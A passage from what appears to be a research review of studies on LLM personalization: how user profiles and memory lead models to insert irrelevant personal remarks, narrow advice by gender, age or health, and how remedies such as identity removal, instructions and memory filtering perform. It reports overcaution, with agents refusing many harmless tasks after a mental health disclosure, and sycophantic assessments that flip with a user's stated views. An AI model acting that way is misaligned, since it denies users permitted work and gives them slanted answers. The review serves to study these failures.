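| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 | 10.7 | 98.6 | 21.5 |
| Average of 13 models | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |

With a profile, GPT-5.4 scored 86.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0, equivalent to average ratings of about 4.5 and 1.5 on the original scale. Details from the same profiles appeared in most of Haiku's answers but seldom in GPT-5.4's, so a model can receive a long list of personal facts and mostly keep them out of a factual answer.

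The scores of individual models are less certain than they appear in the table. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues varied the number of retrieved passages. With a profile and three passages, the same setup as the main test, Haiku scored 51.0, compared with 15.6 in the main test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.0, compared with 79.1. They do not explain the difference. Some models clearly bring up the profile much more than others, but it is less certain which ones do.

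### Why retrieved memory did so little damage in PRISK

Wang and colleagues estimated the two effects with a regression on 800 ratings, four for each of 200 combinations of question and user. With *P* = 1 if the prompt contained a profile and *M* = 1 if the system could retrieve memory, the model was

rating = β₀ + β₁*P* + β₂*M* + β₃*PM* + a term for the question and user + error

For irrelevant personalization, β₁ was −2.05, β₂ was −0.01 and β₃ was +0.36. A profile alone therefore lowered the rating by about two points out of five, and memory alone barely changed it. Together they lowered it by 2.05 + 0.01 − 0.36 = 1.70 points, slightly less than the profile did alone.

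This seems to contradict *OP-Bench*, where memory did great damage. The most likely explanation is that PRISK first runs a *router*, a program that checks whether a question calls for memory and can skip the search if it doesn't. If the router skips the search for a question about GDP, the prompt is the same as it would be without memory, and so is the expected score. The systems in *OP-Bench* retrieved items even for unrelated questions.

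Wang and colleagues do not report how often the router skipped the search, so this explanation is an inference. Their results on requests for advice support it. A router should be more likely to search when someone asks how to deal with stress at work than when they ask for a definition, and on requests for advice, memory alone reduced the average share of useful options in the answers from 81 to 55 percent.

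The two studies also use the word "memory" for different things. In PRISK it means passages from earlier conversations. The closest equivalent in *OP-Bench* is RAG, which did the least damage. The other three systems condense conversations into notes, which can amount to a profile. The results are therefore compatible. Models intrude most when the prompt contains a description of the person that nobody has checked for relevance to the question, whether the application calls it a profile or a memory.

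Wording may matter as well. In OpenAI's audit of names, the warning attached to custom instructions may have reduced their effect.

### Mentioning an attribute and harming the answer

An answer can mention an irrelevant attribute and still be good. Haiku correctly explained GDP to a user whose profile described a grieving widower, then added "Given your background as a retired police officer" and compared GDP to crime statistics, which measure a city's safety. The comparison is odd but does little harm. When a student asked what a balance sheet shows, Haiku explained it correctly, then brought up her financial anxiety, lack of sleep and new baby, and suggested counselling. Some users would find this kind and others intrusive.

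Accuracy fell much less than the intrusion scores did. Wang and colleagues gave three models, including Haiku, questions from standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. Adding a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3 percent, whereas Haiku's score for irrelevant personalization, on a different set of questions, had fallen from 100 to 12. A 4.3 percent loss of accuracy matters to someone who relies on the answers, but the attributes in the profile may not have caused it. The test did not include a neutral self-description for comparison, so adding any text might have lowered accuracy.

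The opposite can also happen, when a profile changes an answer that never mentions it. To test this, Wang and colleagues used 100 open-ended requests for advice and 50 invented users. They collected all the options that appeared in the answers to each request, and a model marked which of these would be useful to each user. They then calculated

useful-item recall = useful options in the answer / all useful options for that user

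Adding a profile cut GPT-5.4's recall from 87.4 to 34.2 percent and Haiku's from 83.0 to 35.1 percent. GPT-5.4 rarely mentioned irrelevant attributes in its factual answers, yet a profile narrowed its advice as much as Haiku's. An audit that only searches answers for such mentions would miss the narrowing.

Low recall is not always a fault. A person who wants to earn extra money may be better served by five well-chosen ideas than by a list of 20, and choosing well requires knowing something about the person. The omission becomes a form of overshadowing when it depends on an attribute that has no bearing on whether the option is useful. For each option, Wang and colleagues therefore compared two groups:

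attribute exclusion rate = share of users with the attribute who miss a useful option − share of users without it who miss that option

In a case study, researchers asked about common kinds of side income. Women got more suggestions to sell crafts or do freelance photography, and fewer for better-paid professional work. Users aged 22 or under mostly got suggestions such as online surveys and small digital tasks. Users in poor physical health were less likely to be offered consulting, although the instructions for judging usefulness list it as a reasonable option for someone with a physical illness. These users might never notice the omission, because the list would still look complete.

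These results are more worrying than a stray remark about police work, but the evidence for them is weak. They come from a single question with 42 options, and the researchers mention no correction for testing so many. Each profile also contains ten attributes, so the women may have differed from the men in profession, age or education. Wang and colleagues say a high exclusion rate shows that the attribute causes the omission. To show that, they would have to change only the gender in each profile.

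They did make such a substitution for opinions. Some profiles stated a preference for one school of philosophy over another, and the user then asked for a neutral assessment of a philosopher. When the researchers reversed the preference, 94.8 percent of the assessments reversed too. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assessed Patricia Churchland, who tries to explain the mind through the brain. The profile mentioned that the user liked holism and had a parent with an addiction. Sonnet used the addiction, which was irrelevant to the question, to support its conclusion, calling it "a real-world example of why holistic thinking matters".

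### A mental health disclosure before an ordinary task

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) separates the effect of a sensitive attribute from the effect of describing the user at all, which none of the comparisons above does. It tested agents, which are models that use tools to complete tasks in several steps. The agents carried out 176 harmless tasks in three conditions. The first gave only the task. The second began with a neutral self-description of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and travel. The third added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to this description.

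GPT-4o, which did not see the self-description, graded how completely the agent carried out each task. The table shows three models' average grades as percentages.

| Model | No description | Neutral description | Mental health disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3 | 55.7 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5 | 50.7 | 44.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2 | 54.6 | 51.4 |

GPT-5.2's grade fell by 10.4 points in total. The neutral description accounts for 6.6 points and the mental health disclosure for 3.8, so nearly two thirds of the drop was unrelated to mental health.

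The added effect of the disclosure is smaller and also less certain. It was not significant in any of the eight models after Yildirim adjusted the *p*-values for the number of models compared. For GPT-5.2, the adjusted value (*q*-value) was 0.029 for the neutral description and 0.187 for the disclosure. The confidence interval for the disclosure runs from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 1.0.

Still, the grades of all eight models fell when the disclosure was added to the description. If each grade had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But the grades were not independent, because the models performed the same tasks after reading the same sentence. Any extra sentence might also have lowered the grades.

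Yildirim checked this last possibility in three models by replacing the mental health condition with a physical disability or a chronic health condition. Neither changed the grades significantly, and the largest drop was 2.3 points, compared with drops of 3.6 to 5.0 points for mental health. This suggests that mentioning mental health had its own effect, but the direct comparison between mental health and physical disability showed no significant difference in any model.

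Refusals explain part of the loss in some models. Opus refused 38.1 percent of the harmless tasks after the neutral description and 46.0 percent after the disclosure. GPT-5.2's refusals rose by only 0.6 points, so its loss came mostly from doing the work less completely. The disclosure was in the user's message, as a stored profile might be, but no memory system was involved. If a profile has the same effect, the loss would affect every task, including those for which the user would never have thought to mention their health.

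### Whether models can tell which facts to use

Some models may use an irrelevant stored fact because they misjudge whether it is relevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tests this judgement directly with RPEval, which shows the model a question and a stored preference. The model can ignore the preference, add suggestions based on it to a general answer, or base the whole answer on it. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep.

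People ignored the preference in 86 percent of the cases where that was correct, compared with 38 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 28 percent for GPT-4.1, 12 percent for GPT-5 and 6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt contained three to eight irrelevant preferences, people rejected all of them 75 percent of the time, while no model did so more than 12 percent of the time. The prompt included a reminder to consider whether each preference applied, so inattention is an unlikely explanation for the models' low scores.

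The test concerns tastes and habits rather than disability, race or gender, and its correct answers are partly a matter of opinion. The annotators initially agreed on about 92 percent of the items they checked. A model that makes a wrong choice on the test may also still write a good answer. But when the models wrote full answers, Feng and colleagues again found that the models often overused preferences and rarely neglected a relevant one.

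Model size is a poor guide to how well a model will handle a profile. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their figures only partly support this, since the smallest model had the lowest score. In PRISK, the largest Qwen and Llama models brought up irrelevant attributes somewhat less than the smallest ones did.

PersonaMem-v3 covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and a wider range of situations. It simulates the activity of 200 users across social media, a chatbot, a companion app and a calendar. It tests for failures such as a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's interest in facial surgery. Jiang and colleagues suggest that there may be an "over-personalization tax", in which models that get better at using personal facts also overuse them more. Yet when they added memory modules to the models,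 overuse increased in some and decreased in others. This is the best evidence that memory does not have to make the problem worse.

### The case for personalization

If an assistant stores no facts about its users, they have to repeat themselves, like the participant with multiple sclerosis in the disability interviews. A reliable memory would spare them this, and it might also stop the assistant from suggesting that a wheelchair user go for a walk.

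Memory systems that recall more do not always intrude more. Hu and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4o-mini, using each memory system, could answer questions about past conversations. It answered 78 percent correctly with MemOS, 49 percent with RAG and 6 percent with Mem0. MemOS intruded more than RAG, but so did Mem0, despite its much poorer recall.

People may also like answers that a judge marks down. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate the usefulness of answers from 1 to 5. For the factual questions, the average was 3.1 without personal information, 3.4 with a profile and 3.8 with retrieved memory, although the profile had halved the score for irrelevant personalization. For requests for advice, the average hardly changed, from 4.6 without a profile to 4.5 with one, despite the many missing options. However, the annotators were judging answers to invented users, so they did not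 have to read remarks about their own bereavement. They also couldn't notice that an option was missing unless they already knew it existed.

No one knows how often this happens in commercial products. Of these five studies, only RPEval draws on a deployed assistant, which Feng and colleagues do not name. They examined 100 of its failures. These show that real users encounter the problem, but a failure rate can't be calculated from a sample that contains only failures. The other four studies tested models with memory or profiles that the researchers set up, which may differ from the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

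An application's designers mainly have to choose between putting a personal fact in every prompt and looking it up when it is relevant. The results favour looking it up. In PRISK, retrieved memory left the scores for factual answers almost unchanged, while a profile in every prompt cut the average score by about half. But a search by similarity can miss a fact that matters. The sentence "I feel unwell, what should I do?" has little in common with a note about a wheelchair, so a system that searches only for similar text may again suggest a walk.

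## Where the attribute acts inside the model, and what reduces its effect

A personal fact in the prompt could worsen an answer by making the model's knowledge harder to use, or it could change only what the model writes. In the Black-Scholes example, the model derived the equation when nobody had mentioned a screen reader, but it may have been less able to do so after the mention. If the fact changes only what the model writes, an instruction might be enough to restore the answer with the attribute still in the prompt. Otherwise, the attribute may have to be removed.

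### What the model knows and what it says

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's stated identity changes the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, by choosing between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Before each question, the user stated one of 18 identities, such as Muslim, unemployed, a senior citizen or a person with a PhD. The model's accuracy differed by up to 3.8 percent between identities.

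The researchers then trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether an answer was true or false from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The ten best probes averaged 86 to 87 percent accuracy for every identity. The standard deviation across identities was 0.33 percent of the mean for the probes and 1.12 percent for the model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that identity affects which answer the model gives without changing its factual knowledge.

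The result rules out the simplest form of the opposite view, that stating an identity erases the model's internal distinction between true and false answers. If it did, probe accuracy would have dropped towards 50 percent. But for several reasons, stable probe accuracy does not show that the fault lies only in generation.

A probe with the same accuracy for two identities, such as 680 of 790 answers, may be right about different answers for each. The comparison also favours the probes, because averaging ten scores reduces variation. If the ten scores varied independently, averaging them would reduce a variation of 1.12 percent to about 0.35 percent, close to the figure for the probes. The scores are probably not independent, so averaging is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

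A probe may also pick up the wording of an answer rather than the model's knowledge, and the candidate answers had the same wording for every identity. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a *floor*, the accuracy of a program that has only the text. With the highest possible accuracy, or ceiling, set to 1, the share of the remaining room that the probe fills is

share = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

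If the text alone allowed 80 percent accuracy on TruthfulQA, a probe with 86.5 percent accuracy would close only about a third of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. Zhang and colleagues do not report a text-only baseline, so the true share is unknown.

Garg's results for earlier truth probes are mixed. For statements that compare two numbers, a classifier given only the text reached 97 to 99 percent, so the probes could add almost nothing. But when Garg trained the classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it did no better than chance (49 percent), while the published probes reached 97 percent. Models therefore seem to represent truth in a way that goes beyond wording, at least for simple statements.

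The model may not use the information a probe finds, so a researcher would have to intervene to locate the fault. For example, they could copy activations from a run without the identity into a run with it, one layer at a time, and check where the correct answer returns.

### Looking for the user inside the model

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for the attribute itself in the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. They trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, using 13,900 synthetic conversations. According to Garg, the probes reached 94 to 98 percent accuracy, but a classifier given only the words of the conversations reached 92 to 98 percent. Because the conversations were written to reveal the attribute, the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents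 it.

Neplenbroek and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of their models. They followed each user's introduction with the unfinished sentence "I think the demographic attribute of this user is". This prompt has a similar drawback to forcing a model to guess. The next word should be an attribute, so the probe may detect a guess the model would not have made while answering an ordinary question.

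Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, went further and altered the representation. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and about 58,000 conversations. They first asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user, for example whether the user's income was low, middle or high. They then trained two linear maps, *A* and *B*. From the activations *h* of a model that has read the conversation, *A* extracts 128 numbers:

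*v* = *Ah*

The map *B* adds these numbers to the activations *g* of a second copy of the model, which has received only the question about the user:

*g*′ = *g* + *Bv*

The researchers adjusted the maps until the second copy's answers matched those of the first as closely as possible. The second copy never receives the conversation, so any information it needs about the user has to come from *v*.

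To change an attribute without changing the prompt, they subtracted the average *v* for one group, such as users the model considers male, from the average for another and added the difference to the activations through *B*. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 78 percent of the answers about the user's attribute, compared with 21 percent when they edited the activations without the maps and 13 percent when they added random numbers. The edit with the maps was imprecise, since it also changed 37 percent of the answers about the 12 other attributes.

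Such edits also changed ordinary answers, including a film recommendation and the main character of a story. These are only examples, and Holmov and colleagues did not measure whether the edits made answers less accurate or less thorough. Their results show that a model's internal representation of its user can influence what it writes, but not that this representation causes overshadowing. A direct test would keep the mention of the screen reader in the Black-Scholes conversation, remove the model's representation of the user as blind, and check whether the model includes the equations again.

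They also found that probes trained on prompts that state an attribute outright scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations, where the probes had to predict what the model had inferred about the user. Probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on that task. These results limit what we can conclude from prompts that state an attribute. A disclosed attribute and an inferred one may look quite different inside the model, and a remedy that works for one could fail for the other.

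### Removing the attribute before the model answers

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose does not depend on where the fault lies. It keeps irrelevant attributes away from the model while it works out the answer:

1. A small language program marks phrases in the question that state an identity.
2. A language model judges, for each phrase, whether removing it would change the information needed for a correct answer. If it is unsure, it keeps the phrase.
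3. The model deletes the irrelevant phrases or replaces them with a neutral word such as "individual".
4. The model answers the rewritten question.
5. Optionally, the model adapts the style of that answer to the user's identity. A check then compares the two versions, and if their meaning differs, the user gets the neutral one.

To measure the effect, the researchers calculated how far the scores for different identities spread around their average. With *N* identities, a score *s*ᵢ for each and an average score *s̄*,

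dispersion = (|*s*₁ − *s̄*| + … + |*s*_N − *s̄*|) / *N*

For example, accuracies of 78, 80 and 82 percent for three identities have an average of 80 and a dispersion of (2 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1.3 percentage points. The dispersion does not depend on the average, so it would be zero if every identity lowered accuracy by ten points.

The table shows the dispersion in percentage points, averaged over Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 8B. It covers steps 1 to 4 and a simpler remedy, which is to instruct the model to ignore the user's identity.

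| Benchmark | No remedy | Instruction | Identity removed | Reduction from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 77% |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 89% |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 73% |
| StrongReject (harmful requests) | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 57% |

The largest reduction, 89 percent on MMLU-Pro, depends heavily on one model, gpt-oss-20B. Without a remedy, its dispersion was 4.48 points, about ten times that of the other two models. If it is excluded, the reduction falls to 59 percent. The limit of 512 tokens per answer may have caused this high dispersion by cutting off some of the model's reasoning before it reached a choice, but the researchers do not examine this.

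Some reduction in dispersion was inevitable, because removing the identities makes the 18 versions of a question almost the same text. The remaining dispersion approximates the noise floor, plus the effect of any phrases the system missed. For Llama on TruthfulQA, it is 0.15 points, or about one question out of 790. The noise floor between independent runs is probably higher, because the researchers used a fixed random seed, which normally makes a model give the same answer to identical prompts.

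The spread before the remedy is harder to interpret, because some of it may also be noise. The standard deviation of Llama's accuracy across identities was about 0.9 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a spread of that size if two runs of the same prompt gave different answers to about 13 percent of the questions. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so they can't rule this out. They also did not include neutral self-descriptions for comparison.

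The evidence is clearer that the rewriting did not harm accuracy on these benchmarks. Llama scored 80.5 percent on TruthfulQA after the system removed the identities and 80.3 percent when the prompt had never contained one. On the other three benchmarks, the two scores also differed by at most 0.3 points.

### What removal can take away

What the system removes depends on the judgement of relevance in step 2. Two of the researchers checked 500 rewritten questions and approved 98.8 percent. In one error, the system deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. In another, it kept "I am a full-time worker" before a question about whether Americans work longer hours than they used to, because the two share a topic.

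This is an easy test of relevance, because the researchers attached the identities to general-knowledge questions whose answers rarely depend on who is asking. A system that deleted nearly every statement about the user would also have done well. A case like that of the wheelchair user who felt unwell would be harder to judge, because the attribute doesn't affect the likely illness but does affect the advice.

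The system could also lose useful formatting. It keeps an explicit request for bullet points, but a mention of a screen reader only implies a request for readable equations. Step 5 could restore this adaptation. When the researchers used it to adapt answers to a user with a high school education or a PhD, the reading level changed substantially while the dispersion stayed low. The check for equivalent meaning would still have to be strict, because accepting a comparison with an insurance policy as equivalent to the Black-Scholes equation would bring back the original problem.

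Removing the user's identity from a question does not necessarily make the answer neutral. When Holmov and colleagues averaged the representations of all users in their data, the result in all three models corresponded to a middle-income European man, although with low confidence. Deleting "I am a woman" may lead the model to answer as if the user were this man. For a question about tax law in Kenya, assuming a European user could do more damage than the deleted phrase would have.

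The method also covers only identities that the user states. It worked on three phrases from real chats, including "I was born in 1985", which had changed Llama's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. But it cannot remove a dialect or a name's associations, and it does not cover the question about JAWS settings, which contains no identity phrase. Zhang and colleagues did not test disabilities or earlier turns.

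### Telling the model to ignore the attribute

An instruction is much easier to add than a system that rewrites questions. Zhang and colleagues instructed the model to answer "without using or assuming any user identity, demographics, or persona". This reduced dispersion by 11 percent on TruthfulQA, 73 percent on MMLU-Pro and 10 percent on AmbigQA, but raised it by 32 percent on StrongReject.

Both extreme figures come from gpt-oss-20B. For the other two models together, the instruction reduced dispersion by only 2 percent on MMLU-Pro and 8 percent on StrongReject. The instruction seems to have had little effect on those two models and a large, unpredictable effect on gpt-oss-20B. This is mild evidence that models can't easily ignore an attribute once it is in the prompt.

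Such an instruction also makes no exception for relevant attributes, so a model that followed it perfectly would ignore a patient's age when asked about a drug dose.

Bhansali and colleagues tested a more selective instruction on two epilepsy cases, each with two versions of the patient. In the first case, a 32-year-old with normal brain scans and recordings has had three episodes of collapsing, shaking and losing consciousness. The patient is either a male banker from Texas or an undocumented woman from Mexico who smells and wears dirty clothes. The correct diagnosis is epilepsy in both versions. In the second case, a 25-year-old who already takes epilepsy medication has had a seizure in the past year, and the correct answer is to adjust the treatment. The patient is either an investment banker with a gold watch or an unemployed woman from Panama in tattered clothing.

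The added instruction was to consider whether any irrelevant facts might have been different and to "think about the most likely diagnosis after all irrelevant facts are removed". The treatment case had a similar instruction. Six models answered each version ten times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for the affluent patient and then for the poor patient.

| Model | Diagnosis | Diagnosis with instruction | Treatment | Treatment with instruction |
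|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 0 | 80 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 70 / 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
| All six | 58 / 13 | 68 / 42 | 63 / 38 | 67 / 58 |

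Overall, the gap between the patients fell from 45 to 27 percentage points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment. Gemini and GPT-5.2 improved greatly. Sonnet's diagnostic gap grew from 70 to 100 points, although a drop from three correct answers out of ten to none could be chance. Its treatment gap shrank from 80 points to 10, partly because its answers for the affluent patient got worse. Opus had no diagnostic gap before the instruction because it got every diagnosis wrong, which is a reason to report accuracy alongside any measure of equality.

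The 8-point treatment gap is an average in which gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. Grok and Kimi did slightly better for the poor patient before the instruction, and Gemini did so after it. If the average ignores the direction of each gap, it still fell substantially, from 35 points to 12.

It is less clear why the instruction helped. Accuracy also rose for the affluent patients, so part of the benefit may have come from telling the models to think again. A control instruction to reconsider the case carefully, without mentioning irrelevant facts, would have isolated that effect. The study also has only two cases, and the patients differ in gender and nationality as well as wealth, so the results don't show which detail caused the original gap.

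Some of those details could matter in a slightly different case. A parasitic brain infection common in parts of Latin America can cause seizures, so a doctor would want to know where the patient grew up. Here, a normal scan makes that infection unlikely. Poverty may affect whether a patient can afford a new drug or return for a check-up. A model that discards these facts as irrelevant to the diagnosis should consider them again when it plans the treatment.

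### Having the model check before it answers

In PRISK, Wang and colleagues tried a two-step remedy in which the model first reasoned about whether it needed the personal information to answer the question, then wrote the answer. The table shows the results with both a profile and retrieved memory. As before, a high score for irrelevant personalization means few needless personal remarks, and recall is the share of useful options in the advice.

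| Model | Irrelevant personalization: before | After | Recall: no personal information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 30.6 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 | 81.0 | 71.3 | 22.1 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 51.7 | 96.5 | 84.1 | 36.6 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1 | 85.5 | 77.8 | 46.9 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5 | 100.0 | 86.5 | 39.1 | 45.4 |

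The check removed most of the needless remarks but hardly widened the advice. Haiku regained about nine tenths of what it had lost on irrelevant personalization and about a sixth of what it had lost on recall. The size of the gain on irrelevant personalization is uncertain because Haiku had an unexplained score of 51.0 in the test that varied the number of passages, but a rise from 51.0 to 91.0 would still be substantial.

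Wang and colleagues suggest that personal information changes the set of answers a model considers, so suppressing explicit mentions leaves the deeper effect in place. They did not look inside the models, and a simpler explanation is that the models judge the profile's relevance as a whole. A profile has no bearing on what GDP measures, but it can affect how someone might earn extra money. A model that checks whether the profile is relevant to the question about money will reasonably treat it as relevant and then use all of it, including the parts that should not matter. Checking each attribute separately, as Zhang and colleagues do in their relevance check, might work better.

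The check could also remove personal touches that people like, as PRISK's usefulness ratings suggest. Some students may understand a balance sheet better with an example from their own job. Ignoring the profile is a greater risk when the model gives advice. It might recover its long list of options, but the list would include physical work for someone who is too ill to do it.

### Filtering what memory returns

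Hu and colleagues tested five ways of cleaning up retrieved memory on OP-Bench and on their test of how well a model recalls past conversations. Two methods had a model delete irrelevant memories before the answer was written, one using a short reminder and the other using worked examples and written reasoning. Two more condensed the memories into a few notes relevant to the question. The fifth, self-critique, had the model draft an answer, criticise its use of the memories and rewrite the answer.

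The filter with worked examples gave GPT-4o-mini the largest overall gains with three of the four memory systems. The table shows its effect on the scores for unrelated and bait questions and on the percentage of correct answers about past conversations.

| Memory system | Unrelated: before → after | Bait: before → after | Recall of past conversations: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 77.6 → 74.6 | 59.0 → 50.0 | 48.7 → 44.3 |
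| Mem0 | 48.2 → 88.7 | 46.2 → 70.0 | 6.1 → 16.0 |
| MemU | 38.0 → 79.5 | 37.4 → 49.8 | 56.8 → 53.6 |
| MemOS | 44.6 → 79.8 | 35.4 → 45.8 | 77.9 → 69.4 |

The filter helped most when the system had condensed conversations into notes about the person and the question was unrelated to those notes. In the budgeting example, it replaced the long notes with a statement that there was no relevant context. The filter brought the other systems back to roughly the level of plain RAG, or somewhat above it. It made RAG's own results slightly worse, and all five methods lowered the score on bait questions. A passage that passes a filter is labelled as relevant in the prompt, which might make the model more likely to use it, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

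Self-critique left Mem0's score on unrelated questions almost unchanged at 48.1. In PRISK, a check before the answer worked well. The timing of the check may matter, because self-critique rewrites a draft that already contains the personal remarks. But the two studies used different models and prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Bait questions are difficult partly because people might disagree about what counts as a good answer. In one example, a user with several notes about dogs asked for a fun way to spend a free afternoon. The filter kept all the notes, the model suggested taking the dogs to the park, and the answer scored 0.2 out of 1. Many dog owners would be happy with that suggestion, so a stricter filter might disappoint the user even though it would raise the score.

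The loss of recall is a more definite drawback. With MemOS, the share of questions about past conversations that the system answered fell by 8.5 percentage points after filtering. Some of the lost facts could matter to the user's safety, such as a spinal injury that rules out certain exercises. Filtering also delayed the answer, which itself took about three seconds, by an average of 1.2 seconds with the reminder, 3.2 with the worked examples and 4.1 with the self-critique.

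### Changing the model itself

The remedies described so far leave the model unchanged, but developers can also train a model to treat matched prompts alike. Zhang and colleagues list several attempts from 2024 and 2025. Some rewarded less biased answers, one trained the model towards a desired distribution of outputs, and another reduced the attention the model gives to sensitive words. According to Zhang and colleagues, such training requires many labelled examples, and outsiders can't apply it to a closed model. Little of the earlier work on remedies addressed answers that become less accurate or complete without ever mentioning a group.

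OpenAI's audit of names offers some evidence that training helps, since harmful gender stereotypes became much rarer after the final stage of training. But that stage changes much else about a model, and the audit did not identify which part of it reduced the stereotypes.

Developers could also edit activations, as Holmov and colleagues did. In principle, this could suppress an attribute that the model has inferred from writing style, which deleting text from the prompt cannot do. But their method is not yet precise enough, because it also changed more than a third of the answers about other attributes. For example, suppressing an inference about a user's gender might also change what the model infers about their education.

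Training carries a particular risk because it affects every later conversation. If the correct answer is the same within every training pair, a model can get them all right by ignoring every personal fact, including relevant ones. Both the training data and the tests of any remedy would need pairs where the answer should change as well as pairs where it should not. None of the four tests by Zhang, Bhansali, Wang, Hu and their colleagues checked whether a model with the remedy would still adapt its advice to a relevant disability.
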